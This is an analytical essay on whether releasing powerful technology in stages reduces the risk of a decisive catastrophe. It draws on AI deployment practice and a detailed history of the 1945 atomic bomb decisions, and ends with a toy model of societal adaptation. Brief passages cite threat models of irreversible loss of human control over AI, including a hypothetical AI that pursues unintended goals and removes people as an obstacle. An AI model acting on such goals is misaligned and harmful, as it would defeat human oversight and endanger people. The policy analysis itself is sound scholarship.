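# Gradual or sudden release of a powerful technology: does releasing it in steps reduce the danger of one decisive event?

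## What gradual and sudden release mean

A powerful new technology can reach the world suddenly, in one step, or gradually, in a series of smaller ones. The atomic bomb is the usual example of sudden release. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first detonation, and AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that no weaker nuclear weapons appeared in between. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly released their systems gradually, each somewhat stronger than the last.

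People who argue about this often mean different things by "gradual", so the terms need some care.

### Developing, disclosing and releasing

Releasing a technology means making it usable by people outside the group that built it, or using it on them. The second case covers weapons, such as a bomb dropped on a city whose inhabitants have never been able to use one. Release differs from development, which is building the technology, and from disclosure, which is telling outsiders that it exists or what it can do.

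Development, disclosure and release can each be slow while the others are fast. A firm may improve a product in small increments for years, say nothing about it, and then put it on sale everywhere at once. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked AI systems that produce text or images by how much access outsiders have to them. The most closed are systems that only a select group inside the developer knows about, even after training is complete. Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher were disclosed but not released: the public knew they existed but had no access to them. Governments can also learn of a system before the public may use it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described weeks of talks with senior US officials before the wide release of the GPT-5.6 models. He did not detail what the company had changed, according to Fortune's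 *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

Progress that seems gradual to the people building a technology can seem sudden to everyone else. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said that AI progress felt "pretty continuous" to him. Fridman replied that from outside it looked like a series of leaps. Altman took this as a sign that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and should perhaps release its models in even smaller steps.

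### Four things that can grow in steps

Staged release is release in planned steps, each larger than the last in at least one of four respects.

- Strength is what a single unit can do. A learner may ride a motorcycle with a small engine before moving up to a large one.
- Number is how many units are in use. A city might try fifty rental scooters before it permits five thousand.
- Openness is how much outsiders know about what exists. A carmaker may show a sketch, later the specifications, and later still the car itself, all before anyone can buy it.
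- Access is who may use the technology, and on what terms. A new swimming pool may admit club members for a month before it lets in the public.

AI developers have used or proposed all of these. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four sizes over nine months, so its strength increased in steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group of customers and widening it, so that both number and access grow. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers and the broad design first, then offering the model through an API (an interface to a copy on the developer's own servers), and only later releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). That sequence starts with openness as defined here and ends with access. Writers on AI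 often call both openness, which obscures that a developer can publish a great deal about a system without letting anyone use it.

Some steps are much easier to take back than others. A developer can update a model or switch it off for everyone while it runs only on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts staged release to limited groups of users among the choices that can substantially affect exposure to risk. That benefit depends on the developer's ability to keep to the stages, as the Stable Diffusion leak shows.

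### Two plans that both pass as gradual

Under one plan, developers release weak versions of a technology early, while still working on stronger ones. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman described it as putting "early versions of the technology" into the world so that people can form intuitions about it, and so that society and the technology can change together.

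Under the other plan, the builders finish the technology, hold it back, and release it in stages. The clearest recent version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which divides the time until launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans, is ready for use. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and rollout at scale. For many of the input values Bostrom tries in his model, the best course is to move quickly through Phase 1 and then pause briefly. The recommended pauses are short because he counts only the length and quality of life of people now living, many of whom would die during a long wait. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* rejects the paper as an argument for accelerationism.

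Releasing weak versions early exposes the public to the technology sooner, and holding back the finished version delays that exposure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a way to estimate how this timing affects risk. The paper models the risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, which is the chance each month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Part of the hazard accrues each month that a model of a given capability is in use. If that part alone were 0.01 a month, releasing the model a year early would add 0.12 to *H*, and holding it back for a year would avoid or postpone the same amount.

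Weak versions presumably carry a much smaller hazard, so releasing them early may well be worth the extra exposure, but advocates of early release have to show what benefit that exposure brings. An argument for one plan can even count against the other. For example, the argument that safety researchers need more time before the public uses a system favours holding it back. But if developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn in a laboratory, that favours early release and gives little reason to withhold a finished product.

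GPT-2 shows how easily the plans can be confused. OpenAI already had all four sizes when it began releasing them in stages. It explained in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it did not release them together because it was concerned about misuse of the larger models, and that findings from the smaller ones informed decisions about the larger. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an older outlook, in which AGI would arrive at one discontinuous moment, and contrasted this with iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, disagreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy. Brundage has the stronger case on learning, since each size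 informed the handling of the next, but on timing, OpenAI was holding back models it already had.

### Decisive events and accumulative risk

A decisive event is one event, or a few close together, that settles the outcome and cannot be undone. The phrase appears in writing on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word catastrophe for a "single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when added together. In the standard AI example, a system far more capable than people pursues a goal its makers did not intend and removes people as an obstacle.

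Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative kind of risk, in which smaller disruptions, none of them fatal, weaken political institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and the infringement of rights. The collapse still has a final trigger, but the accumulated damage explains most of it.

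The distinction matters because staged release is meant to reduce the danger of one decisive event. A long series of releases, each too small to cause much concern, could make one great shock less likely while adding to the slow build-up that Kasirzadeh describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point by defining *G* as the capability of AI minus the capacity to control it. *G* grows whenever capability grows faster than control, however smooth the growth. The paper also cautions that a widening gap may still be small and does not by itself show that control is inadequate.

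Slow harms might not pile up unopposed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and others like it include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out people who notice what is happening, organise and resist. The criticism is fair but offers limited comfort, because Jedlička also expects serious social conflict. He thinks merely expecting very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society before any such system exists. If so, society could change suddenly even if the technology developed gradually.

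### The argument for steps, taken apart

The best-known argument for releasing AI in steps is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), in which Altman wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He wanted the company to deploy less powerful versions first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Together with his later remarks, the argument contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

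The first is that steps give time to adapt. People need to understand what is happening, economies need to adjust, and legislators need to write rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), written by people with no stake in releasing products, also observes that legislation takes time in a democracy, especially when it rests on wide deliberation, and that institutions and culture adjust slowly. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives the example of cars, arguing that they became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts and other systems around them. But steps help only if the intervals between them are long enough for society to respond. In *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*, Fore (2025) reports that Altman said of giving people time to adapt, "you could imagine us getting that wrong". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* allows for a future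 in which superintelligence spreads so fast that society cannot adapt in the "normal way".

Altman's second claim is that developers and society do better when they learn from a tight loop of use, feedback and correction than when they plan without that experience. His reason is that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far.

Altman expected broad access to decentralise power, and he warned of the harm an autocratic regime could do with a decisive lead in superintelligence. He did not explain how releasing the technology in steps would help. Presumably each public version narrows the gap between its developer and everyone else, so no single release shifts the balance of power very far. This works only while the developer is not using anything much stronger internally.

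Altman made the remaining claim, that gradual release alarms people in time, most plainly in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. "AI and surprise don't go together," he said. He thought that because OpenAI had talked about each GPT model in turn instead of building in secret until GPT-5, the world had started to take AGI seriously before anyone had to rush decisions about governing it.

These claims call for different kinds of step, so a release plan that serves one well may do nothing for another. Raising alarm requires disclosure, but a convincing demonstration might be enough without any release. A developer can learn a good deal from a few hundred trusted users. Schools, courts and employers can hardly adapt to something that nobody around them is using. Spreading power requires wide access, possibly including downloadable weights, which are the hardest thing to take back.

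A main doubt about the argument is that early steps may not resemble the dangerous one. Bostrom notes that before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, and that not knowing the real system's design limits what they can test. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after the real system is available, which is a reason to pause then rather than rely on lessons from earlier models. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

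Early release may also speed up development. Rivals learn from a successful product what is possible, and its revenue helps pay for the next model. Altman's 2023 statement lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could lead OpenAI to change its plans for continuous deployment. Fore writes that by December 2025 Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" to put more resources into ChatGPT under pressure from Google and other competitors. Altman has said that he prefers AGI to begin soon and then advance slowly, but a race that early releases helped to start could also shorten the later stages, reducing the time to adapt that gradual release was meant to provide.

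## The atomic bomb in 1945 and the steps that were possible

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later, before the public knew such a weapon existed, it dropped one on Hiroshima, and three days after that it dropped another on Nagasaki. This was sudden partly because of physics, since there was no practical way to build a weak bomb first. The rest of the suddenness came from decisions about whom to tell, where to explode the bombs and how long to wait between them.

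### Why the first bombs could not be small

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. This chain reaction grows only if, on average, more than one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes, and above a certain amount, the critical mass, the reaction grows.

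General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) explained that no explosion could happen without a critical mass, and that the material had to come together very fast or the bomb would fizzle. The project had two ways of doing this. A gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. An implosion bomb used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, an artificial element. This worked because denser material has a lower critical mass.

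The yield then depends on how many rounds of fission take place before the heat blows the material apart. In *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, the historian Richard Rhodes told Patel that the number for most modern bombs is 80. In the simplest case, each round doubles the number of fissions. Eighty doublings split about 2.4 × 10^24 nuclei in all, a little under a kilogram of uranium-235, and release roughly 16 kilotons (the energy of 16,000 tons of TNT). If the material flew apart ten rounds earlier, the yield would be about a thousandth of that, or 16 tons, which is still more than the yield of the largest conventional bomb of the war.

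A designer who wanted a small yield would have had to stop the chain reaction at the right round of fission, and each round lasts about a hundredth of a microsecond. Nobody in 1945 could control the reaction that precisely. Groves expected the implosion bomb to yield the equivalent of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, but the Trinity test in New Mexico produced about four times as much.

| Weapon | First exploded | Approximate yield in tons of TNT |
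|---|---|---|
| Grand Slam, the heaviest conventional bomb of the war | March 1945 | 6.5 |
| Trinity device (implosion) | 16 July 1945 | 21,000 to 25,000 |
| Little Boy, Hiroshima (gun-type) | 6 August 1945 | 15,000 |
| Fat Man, Nagasaki (implosion) | 9 August 1945 | 21,000 |

A weaker bomb would also have cost about as much as a strong one. Little Boy held some 64 kilograms of uranium and split less than one kilogram, so a version that split a hundredth as much would have needed nearly the same amount of uranium. The uranium was the expensive part, as separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium took about 60 percent of the project's budget, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong forum post, also says that the builders could not save money by making the bombs weaker or less reliable. AI Impacts' *What's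 up with nuclear weapons?* compares the situation to a shop that sells toothpaste only by the bucket. People who need toothpaste will probably buy the bucket, although many would have preferred a tube.

### How large the jump was

The size of the jump depends heavily on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how much TNT it would take to match one kilogram of each. By this measure, nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT in 1940, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Assuming that explosives had improved exponentially since gunpowder, the paper estimates that the earlier trend would have taken about 7,000 years to reach Fat Man. Using a straight-line trend or leaving out gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years.

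Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that critical mass explains only a tiny part of this jump. Even if nuclear weapons had grown smoothly from feeble to powerful in the seven years after the discovery of fission, each of those years would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. In her view, the jump happened mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and nothing in nature falls between the two. She is right about the trend in explosives, but critical mass matters more to the question of release than to that trend, because it ruled out the feeble bombs that a cautious government might have shown or used first.

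The jump from firebombing to the atomic bomb was small when measured by damage to a city. Patel asked Rhodes whether firebombing, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb were separate categories or "an escalating gradient". Rhodes accepted the phrase for everything up to the hydrogen bomb, whose makers can give it almost any yield. The largest test, by the Soviet Union, reached about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Rhodes also recalled an American official who flew over Japan after the war and saw the same grey, broken roof tiles in Hiroshima as in Tokyo.

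On the night of 9-10 March 1945, American bombers levelled nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed 90,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Little Boy destroyed about five square miles of Hiroshima. Estimates of the deaths by the end of 1945 run from about 70,000 to 140,000 at Hiroshima and from 40,000 to 70,000 at Nagasaki. Five months before the atomic bombings, then, one conventional raid had done damage on the same scale as an atomic bomb, and Japan had fought on.

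The comparison with Tokyo makes the step from firebombing to atomic bombing look somewhat smaller than it was. The nuclear historian Wellerstein (2015), in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?*, told a reader that firebombing was generally less deadly than atomic bombing and that Tokyo was an anomaly. Even compared with Tokyo, the figures above imply roughly three to five times as many deaths per square mile at Hiroshima. The Tokyo raid also took nearly 300 aircraft, while Hiroshima took one bomber with a small escort. When Patel asked Rhodes whether people might have come to treat atomic bombs as ordinary weapons, Rhodes answered that the difference between one plane and 400 had been clear to everyone.

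A third measure is cost, and by AI Impacts' estimates the atomic bomb was more expensive than TNT for the same explosive energy. AI Impacts put the price of one more Fat Man at about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or $16,800 for each ton of TNT equivalent. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, also in 2014 dollars. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 a ton. AI Impacts acknowledges that these numbers are weak, because the bomb's price comes from an anecdote about its pilot and the TNT price leaves out the casing and the aircraft.

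Cost per ton of TNT equivalent is also an odd measure. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that firebombing cost roughly $10,000 in wartime money per death, and that each atomic bomb killed some 100,000 people. Ord puts American spending on the project at $1.8 billion over its last three years. Spread over two bombs, that comes to about $9,000 per death, close to the cost of firebombing. But most of the expense was in the factories, and once they were running, another bomb cost only about $25 million in wartime money, or $250 per death.

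Whether a technology arrives gradually depends on which of its properties people have to adapt to. Firebombing can be seen as a weak early version of the atomic bomb, and in a sense it had already put Japan through a gradual release of the power to destroy cities. But it prepared nobody for a single aircraft that could cause as much destruction as hundreds.

### What people proposed in 1944 and 1945

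The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. He soon began urging the American and British governments to talk to their allies about it, above all the Soviet Union. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of the memorandum he gave President Roosevelt in 1944. In it he warned that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". To prevent a secret arms race, countries would have to share information and open their industrial and military preparations to one another. He thought they would do so only in return for a guarantee of common security.

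Bohr thought timing mattered. According to a recollection in The New York Review of Books, he was quite certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he wrote that an approach made after rivals had begun serious preparations might look like "an attempt at coercion". He thought the first conversation need not give away any secrets. Governments could ask one another what they would do if physics that everyone already knew in outline led to such a weapon.

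In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they refused to tell the world about "tube alloys", their code name for the project. They agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against the Japanese, who would be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

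The next proposal came from a committee of seven scientists that the physicist James Franck chaired at the project's Chicago laboratory. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb before representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. America could then say to the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If the United Nations and American public opinion approved, the bomb could still be used on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular region.

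Franck and his colleagues cared most about what would come after the war, though people often remember this as a plan for ending it without killing anyone. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, even if they fell on cities. They worried that nobody would trust a country that secretly prepared such a weapon, suddenly used it, and then proposed to ban it. If no agreement to ban the bomb was achievable, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start an arms race that America had good reason to delay. They guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

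Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 12 June, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016). Stimson put the question to a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb. On 16 June the panel answered in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

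In less quoted parts of the same document, the panel recommended telling Russia, France and China beforehand that the weapon might soon be ready, and asking for suggestions about cooperation. It also said it had no "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. Whether a demonstration would sway the Japanese cabinet was one of those problems, so the panel's verdict deserves less authority than it has usually had.

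The Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and advisers that handled atomic policy, had already concluded on 1 June that the bomb should be used as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). It confirmed this on 21 June. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that neither the committee nor the panel seriously considered the Franck Report's ideas on international control. The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then circulated a petition that Wellerstein describes as arguing for a similar approach. Dozens of project scientists signed it, but it never reached President Truman.

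### Four ramps and a production schedule

If the American government had wanted to release the bomb in steps, it could have raised the yield gradually, widened the circle of people who knew, moved from an uninhabited target to a military one and then to a city, or increased the number of states with access. This is only a thought experiment, but the production schedule helps narrow down what was possible.

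In April Groves expected the first gun-type bomb around 1 August and a second only near the end of the year. He expected implosion bombs every ten days from late August if all went well. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, published a telephone conversation of 13 August in which Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to Groves, gave General John Hull the later plan. Planners expected the next bomb around 23 August and roughly three a month after that, for a possible total of seven by the end of October. With the two already dropped, that would have made nine before the invasion of Japan planned for early November.

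There might have been more bombs. Wellerstein reports that after the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium out of Little Boy and using it to make eight implosion bombs. Groves refused because the change would have caused a delay.

### Steps in yield

Starting with a weaker bomb was the one gradual approach that physics ruled out. The engineers could perhaps have deliberately weakened an implosion bomb by compressing the plutonium less, but it would have used the same amount of plutonium and might not have exploded properly. Small nuclear weapons came years later, as refinements of large ones. Rhodes mentions a demolition charge of about 150 pounds that two soldiers could carry.

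Even with better control, a small first bomb would have been a poor compromise. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a bomb with an eighth of Little Boy's yield would still have wrecked about a quarter of the area. It could have killed tens of thousands of people in a city. A bomb with a yield of a hundred tons would have killed far fewer, but it would have done less damage than an ordinary air raid, and the Japanese government, which had endured the burning of Tokyo, would have had little reason to surrender to it.

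Yields later rose in steps. Groves had already told Stimson that bombs might one day reach 100,000 tons, and hydrogen bombs went far beyond that. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was low by the standards of the 1950s, but it was the lowest that the designers of 1945 could offer.

### Steps in disclosure

Governments could have begun disclosure before a bomb existed, starting in 1944 with the cautious question that Bohr wanted them to ask. The next steps might have been the panel's message to the allies, a public announcement after Trinity and a specific warning to Japan. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 was a legal obstacle because it required British consent before the United States told any third party. But Churchill and Roosevelt rejected disclosure together, so the real obstacle was that neither wanted it.

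Their secrecy protected less than they supposed. Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the Russians had been trying to learn about the project since early 1943, partly through espionage. At the Allied conference in Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that America had a powerful new weapon, and by Rhodes's account Stalin knew exactly what he meant. A fuller statement would have given away little that was still secret. It is harder to say what the United States might have gained from one, because Stalin could have taken an open invitation in 1944 quite differently from a hint in the last weeks of the war.

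Earlier disclosure would have helped Japan by giving it time to understand the weapon. Wellerstein points out that the three days between the two bombings were barely enough for the Japanese high command to confirm that the Hiroshima weapon was nuclear, let alone decide what to do. Japan's own nuclear programme had about 100 researchers, by Ord's count, who could have assessed an announcement. Given technical details and photographs of Trinity, they would have had three weeks before 6 August to do so. The cabinet might still have dismissed the announcement as propaganda, and I doubt it would have ended the war by itself.

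A warning could have saved lives even so. Rhodes explains that people in Hiroshima did not go to their shelters because a single plane had always meant a weather flight. The bomb's designers had assumed that people would take cover. Many more would have done so if they had known that one aircraft could carry such a weapon. A warning would also have given Japanese fighters a reason to attack lone bombers, which was one of the risks that advocates of surprise had in mind.

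### Steps in target, and the dispute over a demonstration

A gradual escalation of targets, beginning with a demonstration, was feasible from the start, and it comes closest to what the Chicago scientists wanted. Wellerstein considers a demonstration more feasible "than most people realize". Besides Franck's barren island, he discusses an explosion high over Tokyo Bay, in view of the Imperial Palace, that would have caused few casualties. An explosion on the island would have impressed diplomats, but it needed invitations, travel and some agreement about what the visitors might see. One over Tokyo Bay needed only the aircraft and would have impressed the people who had to decide on surrender.

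A purely military target would have been a middle step. In 1943 planners had discussed the Japanese naval base at Truk, in the Pacific. By 1945 Truk no longer mattered, but Wellerstein notes that other targets would have put fewer civilians at risk. The planners instead merged the last two steps. In June the Interim Committee settled on a war plant with other buildings around it, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. They wanted a target they could describe as military and a first use spectacular enough for the whole world to notice.

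One possible sequence, using the production estimates of the time, would have looked like this.

| Date in 1945 | Possible step | Bombs completed after Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Explosion high over Tokyo Bay | 2 |
| About 15 August | Soviet Union enters the war, the date Stalin had indicated | 2 |
| Late August | Military target with few civilians nearby | 3 |
| September | City, if Japan still refused to surrender | 5 to 7 |
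| Early November | Invasion | Up to 9 |

America had only two bombs in the first half of August, but as many as nine might have been ready before the invasion. A demonstration would have used one of them and left harsher steps available, so the usual objection that America had only two bombs is weak.

The risk of failure is a better objection. Wellerstein says that Los Alamos, the laboratory where the bombs were designed and built, had calculated a fairly high chance that a bomb would not work, and Seeman worried about duds after two successes. A failed display before invited diplomats would have helped the Japanese officers who wanted to fight on. Dropping a bomb over Tokyo Bay unannounced would have avoided the humiliation of a public failure, but a dud might have ended up intact in Japanese waters.

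The main doubt is whether any display could have persuaded the Japanese government. It did not surrender at once even after Hiroshima, so a flash over the sea seems unlikely to have done more. But the government had only three days to respond to Hiroshima alone before 9 August, when the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria and the second bomb fell on Nagasaki. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* also cites the pressure of the blockade, which had fully cut Japan off from outside supplies. Historians still disagree about which of these mattered most. Wellerstein thinks the Soviet invasion may have mattered as much as the bombs, or more. He summarises another historian, Sadao Asada, as arguing that the invasion was strategically more important, but that the bombs were the greater surprise and gave the army a way to lose without disgrace.

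If Asada is right, a demonstration followed by the Soviet attack might have delivered both shocks without destroying a city. The army would have had a weaker excuse to surrender, since a weapon that had killed nobody is easier to dismiss. I suspect the demonstration would have failed by itself but had a modest chance of working in combination with the Soviet attack. Wellerstein gives no odds and says that even today we can't be confident that any of the alternatives would have worked.

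Delay would also have killed people, because the fighting, the firebombing, the blockade and the Japanese occupation of much of Asia would have continued. Suppose that the ramp took three weeks whether or not it worked, that failure led to the same two bombings, and that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed 150,000 people. Let *p* be the chance that Japan surrenders before the ramp reaches a city, and *d* the number of extra deaths in each week of delay. The ramp then saves lives on average when *p* × 150,000 is greater than 3*d*. If *d* is 10,000, *p* has to exceed 20 percent, and if *d* is 25,000, it has to exceed 50 percent. Defenders of the bombing tend to assume a high *d* and a low *p*, critics tend to assume the reverse, and the evidence does not establish either number.

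A longer interval between the two bombs would have avoided most of this difficulty. The order of 25 July allowed commanders to drop more bombs as soon as each was ready. They first scheduled the second mission for 11 August, then moved it earlier because they expected bad weather. The speed seems to have surprised Truman, who then ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. Wellerstein suggests that a longer wait might have made the second bombing unnecessary. If so, it would have spared the 40,000 to 70,000 people who died at Nagasaki.

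The third bomb was about two weeks off, so the army could have held Fat Man for ten days and risked only a further delay from bad weather. The argument for dropping it quickly is that a second bomb so soon showed that the first was no fluke and that America might have many more. Some American officers were considering an even more concentrated attack. On 13 August, when nobody yet knew that the second bomb would be the last, Hull asked Seeman whether to drop each new bomb as it arrived or to save several and "pour them all on" within a short time. He believed that the Japanese would make up their minds within ten days anyway.

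### Steps in the number of states with access

Access to atomic weapons could hardly have spread by August 1945 unless America had handed over finished bombs or the material for them. By Ord's count, five major powers tried to build a bomb during the war, and only the American effort succeeded. Britain came closest to shared access. Under the Quebec Agreement, neither Britain nor America could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, so two states formally controlled the first bombs from the beginning.

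Bohr and Franck wanted to widen access to knowledge while keeping the weapons under control. Franck's committee proposed rationing uranium ore, with resident inspectors who would stop any country from receiving enough for a bomb. A looser version would have allowed unlimited production but tracked every pound of uranium from the mine onwards. Both plans would have taken years to negotiate, and neither could have changed much about August 1945.

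A wider circle might have affected Japan's surrender in one way. During the summer, some Japanese leaders hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, would mediate a peace that protected the Emperor. They did not know that Stalin had already promised to attack. The presence of Soviet observers at an Allied demonstration would have shown them that this hope was empty, perhaps weeks before the invasion of Manchuria did. But Wellerstein thinks Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, may have hoped to finish the war before the Soviet Union joined it and claimed the territory it had been promised.

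American policy was moving towards limiting the number of states with access to the technology. Washington and London had set up a joint trust to buy uranium abroad, and Ord estimates that they controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee concluded on 31 May that the United States should try to keep its nuclear superiority in case international relations deteriorated. Franck and his colleagues thought that neither secrecy nor control of the ore could protect the country for more than a few years.

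## Time to adapt: the largest gap and the total gap

The first argument for releasing a technology in steps is that it gives people more time to adapt. Japan had almost none in the three days between Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A small calculation supports only part of this argument. Spreading a change over time makes society less unprepared at the worst moment, but under simple assumptions it does not reduce the total unpreparedness over the whole period.

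### A model of the adaptation gap

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Let *C* be what a technology can do and *A* what society is prepared for, both in points on the same scale. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, and *A* measures how far society has adapted in this sense. The adaptation gap is *C* − *A*, and it starts at zero.

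Suppose that people prepare faster when they are further behind, so that preparedness rises in proportion to the gap:

d*A*/d*t* = *k*(*C* − *A*)

The constant *k* is the speed of adaptation. If *k* is 0.5 a year and the technology stops improving, the gap halves about every 1.4 years.

If capability jumps by *J* all at once, the gap starts at *J* and has shrunk to *J*e^(−*kt*) after *t* years. If capability rises by the same amount in a straight line over *T* years, the gap grows until the end of the ramp and then shrinks. Its largest value, the peak exposure, is

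(*J*/*kT*)(1 − e^(−*kT*))

This is always less than *J*, and it gets smaller as the ramp gets longer.

Unlike the largest gap, cumulative exposure (the gap added up over time) is the same for a jump, a ramp or any other path to the same level. Preparedness must eventually rise by *J*, and at every moment it rises at *k* times the gap, so the total gap must be *J*/*k*. A longer ramp spreads that total over more years.

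With *J* = 100 and *k* = 0.5 a year, the results are as follows.

| Path of capability | Largest gap | Total gap (points × years) | Years with a gap above 50 | Years with a gap above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 100 | 200 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Two-year ramp | 63 | 200 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Ten-year ramp | 20 | 200 | 0 | 10.0 |

Developers release products in separate steps, so the largest gap also depends on the time between steps. Five steps of 20 points each produce a largest gap of about 31 points if they are two years apart, but about 65 if they are six months apart, because people have less time to catch up before the next step.

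### Which dangers a ramp reduces

Whether a lower peak is worth having depends on how large a gap a catastrophe requires. Suppose an attack on power, water and hospitals together could bring down a country only if the gap were above 50. The jump would then be dangerous for 1.4 years, and the ten-year ramp would never be dangerous. But a small group with one good plan might need a gap of only 10, since it could look for the few institutions that had not prepared. In that case the jump would be dangerous for 4.6 years and the ten-year ramp for about 10.

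The cumulative hazard described earlier converts these periods into probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent a year whenever the gap is above the threshold, then with a threshold of 50 the total risk is about 7 percent for the jump and zero for the ten-year ramp. With a threshold of 10, the total risk is about 21 percent for the jump and about 39 percent for the ramp.

The ten-year ramp is dangerous for longer than the jump when the threshold is below about 19 points, and the two-year ramp is when the threshold is below about 42. So a faster ramp is worse than a jump over a wider range of thresholds, although it adds less time in danger.

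Nobody knows the real thresholds. If every value from 0 to 100 were equally likely, the expected time in danger would be exactly two years for the jump and for both ramps, because the average over all thresholds is the total gap divided by 100. The model therefore supports release in steps only if one already believes that the worst dangers need a large gap. That belief is reasonable for a decisive event, which has to defeat all of a society's defences before anyone can repair them. It is much less plausible for the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes, where damage builds up while society is only somewhat unprepared.

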